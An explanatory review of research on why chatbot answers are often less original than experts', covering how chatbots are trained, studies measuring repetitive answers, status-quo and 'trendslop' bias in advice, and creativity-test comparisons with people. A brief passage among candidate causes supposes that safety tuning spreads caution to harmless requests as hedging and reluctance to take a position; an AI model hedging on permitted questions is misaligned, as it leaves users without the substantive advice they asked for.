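# Why chatbot answers are often less original than those of human experts

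## The complaint and what it would take to test it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs trained first to predict text and then to answer questions. They score very high on tests with known answers. But many people who ask them open-ended questions, which have many acceptable answers, find the replies generic and predictable compared with what a specialist would say. Researchers are studying how far this is true and which stages of making or using a chatbot cause it.

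When a manager asks a chatbot whether a manufacturer should use new technology to automate its workers' jobs or to help the workers do more, the chatbot will usually recommend helping the workers, for reasons that would apply to almost any company. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that gave seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude, choices like this in 15,000 simulations. The models mostly favored the same side, though advice based on the details of each case should have varied. Rewording the question often made little difference. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Natalia Levina, one of the researchers, compares the models to a junior consultant who repeats whatever is popular.

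A specialist might start from the particular company. For example, if the plant is in Germany, management has to consult the works council, the employees' elected body, and that alone may decide what is possible this year. The specialist might also make a claim specific enough to turn out false, such as that the product has three years left and no machine will pay for itself by then. Or they might reject the question because the company's real problem is that nobody will work the night shift.

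Only some of this is original. Every personnel manager in Germany knows about works councils, and mentioning them seems original only because the chatbot didn't. So part of what people call unoriginality may be a lack of knowledge about the case.

### The complaint as critics made it in 2025

Early in 2025 the complaint circulated in a much stronger form. Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, wrote that language models had never done anything important and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, quoted the claim that February and asked for counterexamples. He offered one himself, a rumour about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis and asked a language model for help. The model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that worked, and the chemist could not afterwards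 find the idea anywhere online. In the discussion that followed, Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had devised the conjecture for the purpose, but that finding faults in private computer code would not. Another participant warned that any such test could mislead, because a system that offers enough hypotheses to someone who already knows the answer is likely to offer one that sounds like it.

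Dwarkesh Patel made an older version of the complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly all of human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who knew as much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure. Amodei replied that the models had "a kind of ordinary creativity" but not yet enough skill, and admitted he had no real answer to why their knowledge gave them so little advantage. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025) repeated the question and reported that Patel had still heard no good answers. According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained a month later that the field was producing "overly compliant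 helpers" and that AI only filled in the gaps between known facts.

Patel raised the complaint again in April 2025, on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with the writer Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. As an example of a human discovery, Patel said someone had noticed that magnesium deficiency does something to the brain that resembles a migraine, and had suggested magnesium supplements as a treatment. Alexander answered that people mostly fail to make such connections too. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" but don't see that they share a root until they read it in a dictionary. On this view, remembering facts is easier than finding the useful combinations, because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs and a discoverer needs good instincts about which ones to examine. Kokotajlo added that hardly anyone had built software to make models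 search in this way, and that training had never rewarded the models for it. Patel did not accept that people are so poor at it. He cited the archaeologist David Anthony, who inferred a common ancestral people from the words for "wheel" and "horse" that Indian and European languages share, about a decade before the genetic evidence.

AI has since solved famous open problems, which refutes the strong claim, at least as a claim about what language models can ever do. As late as July 2025, though, the mathematician Daniel Litt still listed long-term planning and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles to high-quality mathematical research by AI alone (quoted in Willison, 2025). The solved problems don't resolve the everyday complaint, and they make it more puzzling, because the companies that make the systems behind these discoveries also make the chatbots that recommend augmentation to everyone.

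### How a chatbot is made

Most of the proposed explanations point to a particular stage in making a chatbot. The first stage is training a model to predict text. A developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token at each point. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which people continued similar passages, so a well-trained model learns rare continuations as well as common ones, in proportion to how often they occur. The result is a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions.

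Post-training is everything the developer does after that to turn the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example instructions paired with good answers. Preference training follows. Human or AI judges compare two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate scoring model to predict the judges' choices, then trains the chatbot to get higher scores from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Safety tuning is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful output, for instance by teaching the model to refuse a request for a poison. Writers often use "safety tuning" to mean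 all of post-training, though most of it has nothing to do with harm.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judges with a program that checks the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics or code. Training reinforces the attempts that pass. OpenAI brought the method to prominence in September 2024 with its model o1. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, explains that models trained this way develop problem-solving strategies on their own, breaking a task into intermediate steps and going back over them. A program cannot check advice to a manufacturer in this way, so RLVR affects a model's answers to such questions only indirectly.

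When a fully trained chatbot answers, software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, first reshapes these by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If three candidate words have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, they become about 52, 28 and 20 per cent at T = 2, and about 91, 7 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. A higher temperature therefore makes answers less predictable, but one word can still dominate if post-training has already given it nearly all the probability. If the three words start at 99.8, 0.1 and 0.1 per cent, the first still gets 94 per cent at T = 2. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* even calls the setting useless in chatbots for this reason. Mode collapse means that a model gives one or a few answers nearly every time though many good ones exist.

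### Why test scores settle little

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in its hardest tier early in 2026, and the model's successor, Claude Fable 5, later solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

A score like that is strong evidence of skill but almost no evidence of originality, because such tests reward only correct answers. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, explains that on Humanity's Last Exam, another hard test, each model gives a single answer, which a grading program compares with a reference answer. A new and better approach to the question earns nothing extra, and a hundred copies of one model that gave the same correct answer in the same words would all get full marks. Somebody has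 also already chosen the question and knows that it has an answer, which in research is often most of the work.

Claude Fable 5 did far less well when the questions were open-ended. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 questions from cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. The researchers wanted local knowledge, and give the example of a works-council step in a German personnel decision. Two experts from the same group graded each reply without knowing which of six models had written it. Fable 5 came first, reaching the pass mark on 56.9% of the questions. Answers by human experts, available for 33 questions, reached it 92.4% of the time.

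The true gap is probably smaller. The experts wrote both the questions they answered and the checklists, and they had to rewrite any question that a weaker model handled too well. Arnal and colleagues also work for a company, Sovrano AI. More importantly for originality, a checklist measures whether an answer is complete and sound, and an answer can be both without containing a new idea.

### Originality, diversity, surprise and insight

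An original answer is both new and of value. The second condition matters because new ideas are easy to produce, and most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong, as *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* warns readers who believe a chatbot has helped them make a discovery. Even a correct new idea may have little value. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that anyone can chain a few known facts into a correct new one, and that the hard part is finding a result that matters, since experts disagree about which results do.

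Insight requires more than originality. An insightful idea changes how an informed reader understands a problem or, in RAND's phrase, makes a person say "I get it now" and build on it. A proof that checks ten thousand cases can be original without giving any insight.

Diversity is how much the answers to one question differ from each other, so it describes a set of answers rather than any single one. It is separate from quality. A hundred different pieces of nonsense are more diverse than a hundred copies of a brilliant answer, which have no diversity at all.

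The surprise of an answer x, measured in bits, is defined as −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4, a model now long superseded, the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. They collected 100 continuations. In 50 of them the policeman sends the man down the second street on the left, so that plot turn has a surprise of one bit. In 18 he sends him down the second street on the right, which has a surprise of about 2.5 bits. Kafka's policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. Nothing like that occurred in the 100 continuations, so its probability for GPT-4 was very likely below 3%, and its surprise above five bits. A reader who sees only one of the continuations can still find it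 fresh, however common its plot is among the other 99.

The calculation has to use the probability of ideas rather than wordings, since any exact sequence of a hundred words is extremely improbable. Xu and colleagues therefore have the model write other continuations from earlier points in the story and measure how often a passage's plot recurs in them. The passage's score is the negative logarithm of that frequency, with most weight on the earliest points. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with four people's ratings of how surprising each passage was. When a model paraphrased ten stories, the scores fell by 4%, while a measure based on wording fell by 15%.

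A high score for surprise does not make an answer good. A policeman who recited the price of herring would be more surprising than Kafka's, but not better. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish that a model would almost never produce. Even among the replies that make sense, far more are odd than right. Suppose that one unlikely idea in a thousand is good, and that a critic recognises it but also accepts 1% of the bad ones. The critic will then accept about eleven of the thousand ideas, and ten of those will be bad. It is therefore easy to make a model less predictable, but doing so helps only to the extent that something can pick out the good results.

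### Compared with whom?

The verdict also depends on whom the chatbot has to match. Amodei's "ordinary creativity" is that of the average person, and a model can match it and still fall short of everyone who does the job for a living. Wyeth and Patel were asking for what the best people do, a standard that nearly all human specialists also fail to meet. People who make the everyday complaint are comparing the chatbot with an expert on the matter at hand. Even that standard is imprecise, because experts disagree. When two of them ranked the same answers in the EuroExec study, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.34, where 1 means full agreement.

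A fair test of diversity compares a hundred chatbot replies with replies from a hundred people, because one expert answering the same question a hundred times would also repeat things. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with the human experts who answer security surveys. The experts gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers that reflected where they had worked. The models tended towards moderate, general answers, and often fell back on generic best practice even when the researchers assigned them distinct expert roles. This may not harm one firm with one question, but it matters more when a whole industry consults the same few models.

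### Candidate causes

Several of these explanations could be true together, and some would leave different traces.

- Learned text patterns: a model that learns what people usually write may hand back the usual view, and the trendslop researchers, by Rogelberg's account, blame the flattering company that words like "augmentation" keep in the training text.
- Preference training: judges may favour familiar text over unfamiliar text of equal quality, a tendency called typicality bias, in which case base models should give more varied answers than the chatbots made from them.
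- Safety tuning: caution that a model learns on dangerous requests may spread to harmless ones, where it would show as hedging and a reluctance to take a position.
- Thin prompts and single samples: users may describe their case in a line and read one reply, and the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) notes how much time it takes to write out a question in full.
- Lack of a way to check ideas: a model may produce good ideas among many bad ones and be unable to tell them apart where no program can test them, which is why *LLM Daydreaming* proposes pairing a model that combines random facts with a second one that criticises the results.
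- Limits in principle: language models may lack something that discovery requires, such as the ability to go on learning from their own thoughts once training has ended.

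## Measurements of how alike chatbot answers are

Researchers measure how alike chatbot answers are by asking one model the same question many times, or by asking many models, and comparing the replies. Most studies compare meanings rather than words, because a model can word the same idea differently each time. They either use a program to turn each text into numbers that represent its meaning, or have a reader name the idea in each answer and count how often each idea occurs.

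### Turning answers into numbers

An embedding model is a program that converts a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity compares two answers that have each been converted to a vector, or list of numbers. The calculation multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. Fifty answers to one question form 1,225 pairs, and averaging over all of them gives a single similarity score for the question.

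This method takes little enough computation to use on millions of texts, but a vector reflects topic, format and tone as well as ideas. Xu and colleagues, whose study of repeated plots supplied the Kafka example, asked four people whether pairs of passages contained the same plot turn. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.50 with their judgements, and three measures based on shared wording had correlations of 0.07 to 0.33. GPT-4's answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.85. The test used only 20 pairs, so these figures are rough.

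Once someone has named the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas sums up the counts:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that contain idea i. Suppose that 80% of the answers contain one idea, 10% a second and 10% a third. The sum Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.64, and e^0.64 is about 1.9. Three equally common ideas would give 3, and two would give 2, so these answers are slightly less varied than if they were split equally between two ideas. Measuring the surprise of each idea in bits gives the same result. The common idea has a surprise of 0.32 bits and each rare one 3.32, which averages 0.92 over all the answers, and 2^0.92 is about 1.9.

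The effective number should be reported with each idea's share of the answers, since a value near 2 can mean two about equally common ideas or one dominant idea with a few rare ones. The result also depends on how finely the labels divide the answers. For example, counting "time is a tide" as a river metaphor gives a lower number than counting it separately.

### Repetition within and between models

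The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used GPT-4o to pick about 26,000 short English questions with many acceptable answers from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. More than half of these questions, which they call Infinity-Chat, ask for creative writing, and 15% ask for ideas. For the main test, they chose 100 questions and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail.

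Each model answered each question 50 times, and in 79% of these sets of 50, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8. Randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

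The researchers' sampling settings explain a little of this. They used a temperature of 1 with top-p = 0.9, a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, those making up the last 10% of the probability. This removes some of the rare continuations that would have made the answers differ. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Even then, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

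The models do not seem to need to give the same answer in order to give a good one. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the raters often disagreed about which was better.

The researchers' most quoted example is a request for a metaphor about time. Each of the 25 models wrote 50 answers. When the researchers plotted the answers' vectors in two dimensions, they saw a large group of answers comparing time to a river and a small group comparing it to a weaver.

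### What the models compared time to

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 of the models in the earlier study. They point out that the two-dimensional map is misleading because two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in their own data, so groups that differ in other dimensions can overlap on the map. Three clustering methods, applied to the fuller vectors, found from 4 to 52 groups per topic. That range is so wide that the counts are good evidence only that there are more than two groups.

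To get a clearer picture, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 label each answer with whatever it compared time to. As a check, a separate run of the model labelled 100 of the answers without seeing the earlier labels, and the two runs agreed every time on whether an answer compared time to a river.

| Answers | Share with a river | Next most common image | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
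| All 750 from the 15 models | 80.5% | sculptor, 18.4% | 6.2 |
| The 617 of these that gave one metaphor | 85.1% | pickpocket, 5.2% | 1.9 |
| 2,150 from the original study | 90.2% | thief, 4.5% | 7.1 |

The weaver came fourth in the new answers, at 13.6%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original ones. The answers had one dominant image and many less common ones, including fire, trains, glaciers and candles, so the description of two clusters was wrong.

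Most of that tail comes from answers that offered several metaphors. These made up 132 of the 750 new answers, and all came from 5 of the 15 models. Of the 37 images, 26 appeared only in these answers. In the original answers, one model that wrote long brainstorming lists had a similar effect, and without it the effective number falls from 7.1 to about 2. Someone who asks for a metaphor and gets only one will therefore nearly always get the river. The correction makes the repetition look worse, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge for the answers that gave one metaphor. They think the tail matters for the remedy, because ideas that a model already produces occasionally should be easier to bring out. Rewording the request did raise their measures of diversity.

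The example of time also makes the answers look more alike than they usually are. The researchers chose time and 11 other topics before collecting any answers, then labelled a sample of 100 answers on each. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but about a third on a typical topic and 23% on nature, the most varied topic. A third is far below the near-total agreement about the river, but these answers came from 15 different models.

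### How much similarity the question itself produces

Random pairs of answers score only 0.1 or 0.2, but they can respond to unrelated prompts, such as a request for a blurb for an invented religion and a question about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than that, whoever writes them, so the comparison can make a score of 0.8 look more remarkable than it is. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs "only a reference for the similarity scale".

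For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs in the original study's data in two ways, by clustering the vectors for 50 questions and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15. The typical similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by clustering and 0.70 for those found by labeling. About 32% of the first group and 20% of the second scored above 0.8, so a high score is weak evidence that two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

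A real effect remains. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with min-p sampling, compared with about 20 to 32% expected if the models had given a different idea each time. The true excess may be larger, because all the answers in the fairer comparison came from chatbots. If chatbots share a writing style that makes different ideas look alike, the 20 to 32% estimate is too high.

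The evidence that different models give similar answers is weaker than the evidence that each model repeats itself. For each question, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models, took the 50 most similar, and found that these came from about eight models on average. They treated this as a sign of convergence, since 50 answers from one model would mean that the models were quite distinct. But if the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 models, so the result is closer to what distinct models would produce.

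In the new metaphors, two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, in line with the original study. The researchers' averages imply about 0.65 for two answers from different models. At least for metaphors, then, someone who wants variety gains more by asking a second model than by asking the first one again.

Neither study compared the models with people. A crowd of people might also choose the river most often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of the questions, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

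### Repeated plot turns in stories

Xu and colleagues could compare chatbot writing with human writing because they started from existing stories. They took 50 from a Reddit forum, all posted by 2018, and 50 plot summaries of television episodes from 2023. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, a model from Meta, wrote stories from the same prompts. The researchers scored every story, human or artificial, with their measure of surprise, using 20 other continuations from each point in the story.

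In one prompt, a police investigator in 1989 finds a 2016 Toyota wrapped around a lamp post. The model's story puts an unconscious driver in the car, and so does a continuation written from little more than the prompt. The investigator later visits a physicist's laboratory, which also appears in a continuation written from a longer part of the story. The human-written stories scored much higher for surprise because the models rarely came up with the plot turns in them.

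LLaMA-3 and GPT-4 also independently came up with many of the same plot turns. LLaMA-3's stories scored more than 6 points below the human ones when LLaMA-3 wrote the comparison continuations. When GPT-4 wrote them instead, LLaMA-3's scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts.

The models also used surprises less well than human authors, who tended to build on a twist. In the models' stories, a predictable passage more often came right after a surprising one. Xu and colleagues link this pattern to plots that resolve too quickly and leave their suspense unused.

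The comparison with people is biased because human and model stories are both scored against continuations written by models. A human story scores well if it differs from what models write, but the score doesn't measure how often 20 people continuing the same story would repeat each other. The researchers also set top-p to 0.5 for the continuations, which discards the less likely half of the probability at each step and keeps the plots conventional. Some of the sameness comes from the prompts, since those that led GPT-4 to ordinary stories also tended to lead people to more ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.48. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 are old models, so these results may not apply to current ones.

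### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat questions once. It also took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model did this for ten objects.

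The researchers sorted the models into nine successive groups by release date. Within each group they compared only models from different companies, so that several versions of one product would not make a group look uniform. They measured the distance between two models as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their answers, averaged over all the questions both answered. They then fitted a straight line to see how distance changed across the groups.

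On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each group, so that companies with many models wouldn't dominate, and the trend line sloped downward every time.

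The larger fall is harder to interpret. The researchers turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector and did not control for length. The distance would therefore shrink if newer models had settled on the same length and layout, even if they listed different uses. The fall on Infinity-Chat covers many more kinds of question but is very small. The repeated analysis shows that the result does not depend on which model represents each company, but it cannot correct for having only one answer per model to each question, or for the small number of models in the early groups.

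Data from Patel and colleagues indicate that answers from different companies' models have moved somewhat closer together. They conclude that the models may be becoming less creative, which is a broader claim than their data support. The convergence could be due to shared training data, similar training methods or distillation (training one model on the output of another). There is no sign that the problem is going away, since the newer models in the metaphor experiment repeated themselves about as much as the older ones.

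### The range of factual claims

The trend is different for factual questions. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to historical events in 12 countries. They asked each model about each topic in 200 wordings, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million answers. They used a language model to split the answers into 70 million claims, and another program to group claims that mean the same, which it judged by whether each implies the other. They then calculated the effective number of claims for each topic.

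A fair comparison needs samples that are equally complete. If a researcher collects the same number of claims from a repetitive source and a varied one, the samples will include nearly all of the repetitive source's distinct claims but only some of the varied one's. Wright and colleagues estimated completeness from the share of claims that appeared only once, since a high share means that many more claims remain unseen. They then trimmed the larger samples until all were about equally complete.

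GPT-5 had the widest range of the 27 models, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top 40 pages of a Google search for the same topic had 3,110, about 19% more. The true gap is probably larger, because the web samples were usually less complete and the researchers could not trim the other samples enough to match. Giving the models search results widened their range a good deal, so part of the narrowness comes from what a model recalls unaided. The comparison is still uneven, since the 40 pages have many authors and few users would ask a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways.

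Except in the Qwen family, the range mostly grew from one generation to the next, with some of the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This can be compatible with the three-year trend, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues measured the range of each model's answers across many wordings of a prompt, whereas Patel and colleagues measured how far apart different companies' models are. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forests that contain the same 50 species. In one, every plot has all 50, and in the other, each plot has a single species but no two plots match. If models have become more like the first forest, each one now gives a wider range of answers, but a second model adds less. The studies also covered different models, and Wright and colleagues included no Anthropic or Google Gemini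 models.

Small models made a wider range of claims than large ones. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same facts. False claims may also explain part of the difference, because the method counts them the same way as true ones.

The models leave out some local knowledge. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and no country showed a significant difference the other way. The questions were all in English, so answers to questions in the local language may differ.

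### Advice that favours whatever already exists

Advice can also be uniform when a model applies the same rule to very different cases. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo. In one of their prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

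The researchers wrote 24 scenarios like this one and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They described each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, and gave all 4,800 prompts to six chatbots. On average, the chatbots supported the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6% of the variation in the answers. However, the researchers found no clear bias of this kind in advice on recipes or home heating.

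People also favour existing policy, which can be reasonable because change has drawbacks. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when action might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not show this pattern.

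The consultants' complaint about "trendslop" describes a similar problem, though it seems at first to be the opposite because those models favoured whatever was fashionable. In both cases, a general preference decides the answer and the details of the case count for less than they should. A specialist who knew the turbines and the birds would presumably start with how many birds a pause would save.

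### What sameness can show about originality

Repetition limits originality when the repeated idea is an old one. If 85% of single metaphors for time are rivers, at most 15% can be original, because the river metaphor is old. Similarity scores alone don't measure originality, because they would be just as high if every model produced the same image and no human had ever used it.

An answer that uses a familiar image can still make a new point. The 604 river answers in the metaphor experiment made 49 different points about time, and the effective number of points was about 15. Neither vectors nor labels measure whether a poet would find any of these points fresh, so a reader has to judge that.

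How much repetition matters depends on the task. A motto loses much of its value if a competitor has the same one, so the two identical mottos from Qwen are a fault even if each reads well alone. In advice, repetition can be good, since two patients with the same illness should usually hear the same thing. A better warning sign is advice that stays the same when relevant facts change, or that changes when the question is only reworded. A similarity score would not detect either fault, and researchers found them only by changing the question and comparing the answers.

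These measurements also don't show whether experts' answers would be less alike. Jiang and colleagues did not ask copywriters for mottos, and Patel and colleagues collected no human answers at all. The human stories came from forum users and television episodes, and the web pages came from high-ranking Google results. These comparisons are useful, but finding out how much of the sameness is due to the chatbots would require experts to answer the same questions under the same conditions.

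## Blind comparisons with ordinary people and experts

The most direct way to find out whether chatbots are less original than people is to give both the same task and compare the results. Psychologists have done this with short creativity tests. Other researchers have compared stories and brainstorming sessions, and a group at Stanford University paid scientists to carry out research ideas from both people and chatbots. In the most careful designs, the judges don't know whether a person or a chatbot produced each answer. This matters because people tend to be biased against creative work by AI, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research up to June 2026.

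Most of the people in these comparisons are paid volunteers rather than specialists, so the results are better evidence about the average person than about the experts people have in mind when they complain that chatbots are unoriginal.

### Scores on creativity tests

Patel and colleagues tracked models over three years with the Alternate Uses Task, which gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a brick. Using the brick to hold down papers counts as more creative than using it to build a house. Judges or a program then rate how original the uses are. Researchers also count the uses, a measure they call fluency.

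The Divergent Association Task takes even less time. Participants list ten words that are as different from each other as possible in all their meanings and uses. A program then converts each word to a vector and calculates the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs:

score = 100 − 100 × average cosine similarity

"Rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart in meaning than "shoes" and "soccer", so they score higher. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, pooled the results of 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions. The average score was 80.9, so the average similarity between two words in a list was about 0.19.

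Early results favoured the models by a wide margin. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on both tasks and on a third that asks for the consequences of imaginary events. GPT-4 scored higher on all three. But Huang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 first wrote as many answers as it could, and the researchers then cut the number to match each person's. In a comparison that limited the model's number of answers in advance, its lead was several times smaller, though the task and scoring also differed.

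The number of tries matters because a longer list is more likely to contain a very good idea. Suppose a model's ideas are no better than a person's on average, but it writes 50 and the judges count only the best. That idea will typically score more than two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average.

In the four independent comparisons that Huang and colleagues examined, the models' lead over the average person ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. The smallest lead came from the largest sample. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Gemini Pro scored about level with it. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, scored lower than GPT-4.

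University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*, a summary of this research, says that the models trailed highly creative people by a significant margin. According to Huang and colleagues, the highly creative group that GPT-4 failed to match was only the top half of participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, higher than 79% of people. GPT-4's lead of half a standard deviation would put its typical list ahead of about 70% of people, but tens of thousands of participants did better.

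The models did less well in another large comparison. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* covers about 10,000 people and nearly 200,000 test results from models. This preprint appears to be an early version of Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*. On average, the models did no better than people, and people were ahead among the highest scores. Telling a model to answer as if it were Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered its score. When the researchers repeatedly told the models to think more creatively, the models began to produce fake answers.

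The two findings about the average are compatible, because one model can beat the average person even if models as a group do not. In both comparisons, people also did better than models at the top of the range.

### Newer models and other tests

Making models larger has helped less and less. Zhuo and colleagues gave the Divergent Association Task to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 700 times each. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank with size, and the researchers' fitted curve turns down beyond roughly 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but the gains still shrank when they excluded those companies' models. They found a similar pattern when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 real films, though that is a less convincing test of creativity because a model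 may remember the film.

Results from other tests depend a good deal on which people take part. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) uses chains of associated words to compare leading models with a representative sample of American adults and with professional actors, chosen as a more creative group. The models did about as well as the general public, and the actors scored higher than both.

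Models have a clearer advantage when a test rewards broad knowledge. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) compared how well 75 people and 35 models found connections between concepts. Every model scored higher on average than the people did. People found a valid factual link 22% of the time and models 59%, while for analogies the figures were 33% and 53%. Most of the difference in scores came from whether the connections were valid rather than how new they were. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models know everything and connect nothing, but finding a link between two concepts that a researcher has already picked is much easier than noticing that the two belong together.

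*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compares teams of models with teams of people on applied problems, where an idea has to be useful as well as new. The top model idea scored 58% higher than the top human idea. Among the best 5% of ideas from each side, the models averaged 0.53 and the people 0.37. Earlier results put the best people ahead, and the paper attributes the difference partly to the tasks, since listing unrelated words is much narrower than solving a practical problem. That seems plausible, but the result for the single best idea also depends on how many ideas each side produced. The study is at least a reason not to assume that the best human ideas are always better than the best model ideas.

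*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) tabulates earlier comparisons and finds that people did better in some and models in others. The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. In one test, for example, 256 people and GPT-4 interpreted ambiguous drawings. GPT-4's interpretations were more varied in meaning, but judges found the human ones more creative.

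The paper lists the use of paid volunteers as another limitation of several of these studies. Someone who earns a small fee for listing uses for a brick may not try very hard, which would make the average person look less creative than they are.

### Whether the tests measure originality

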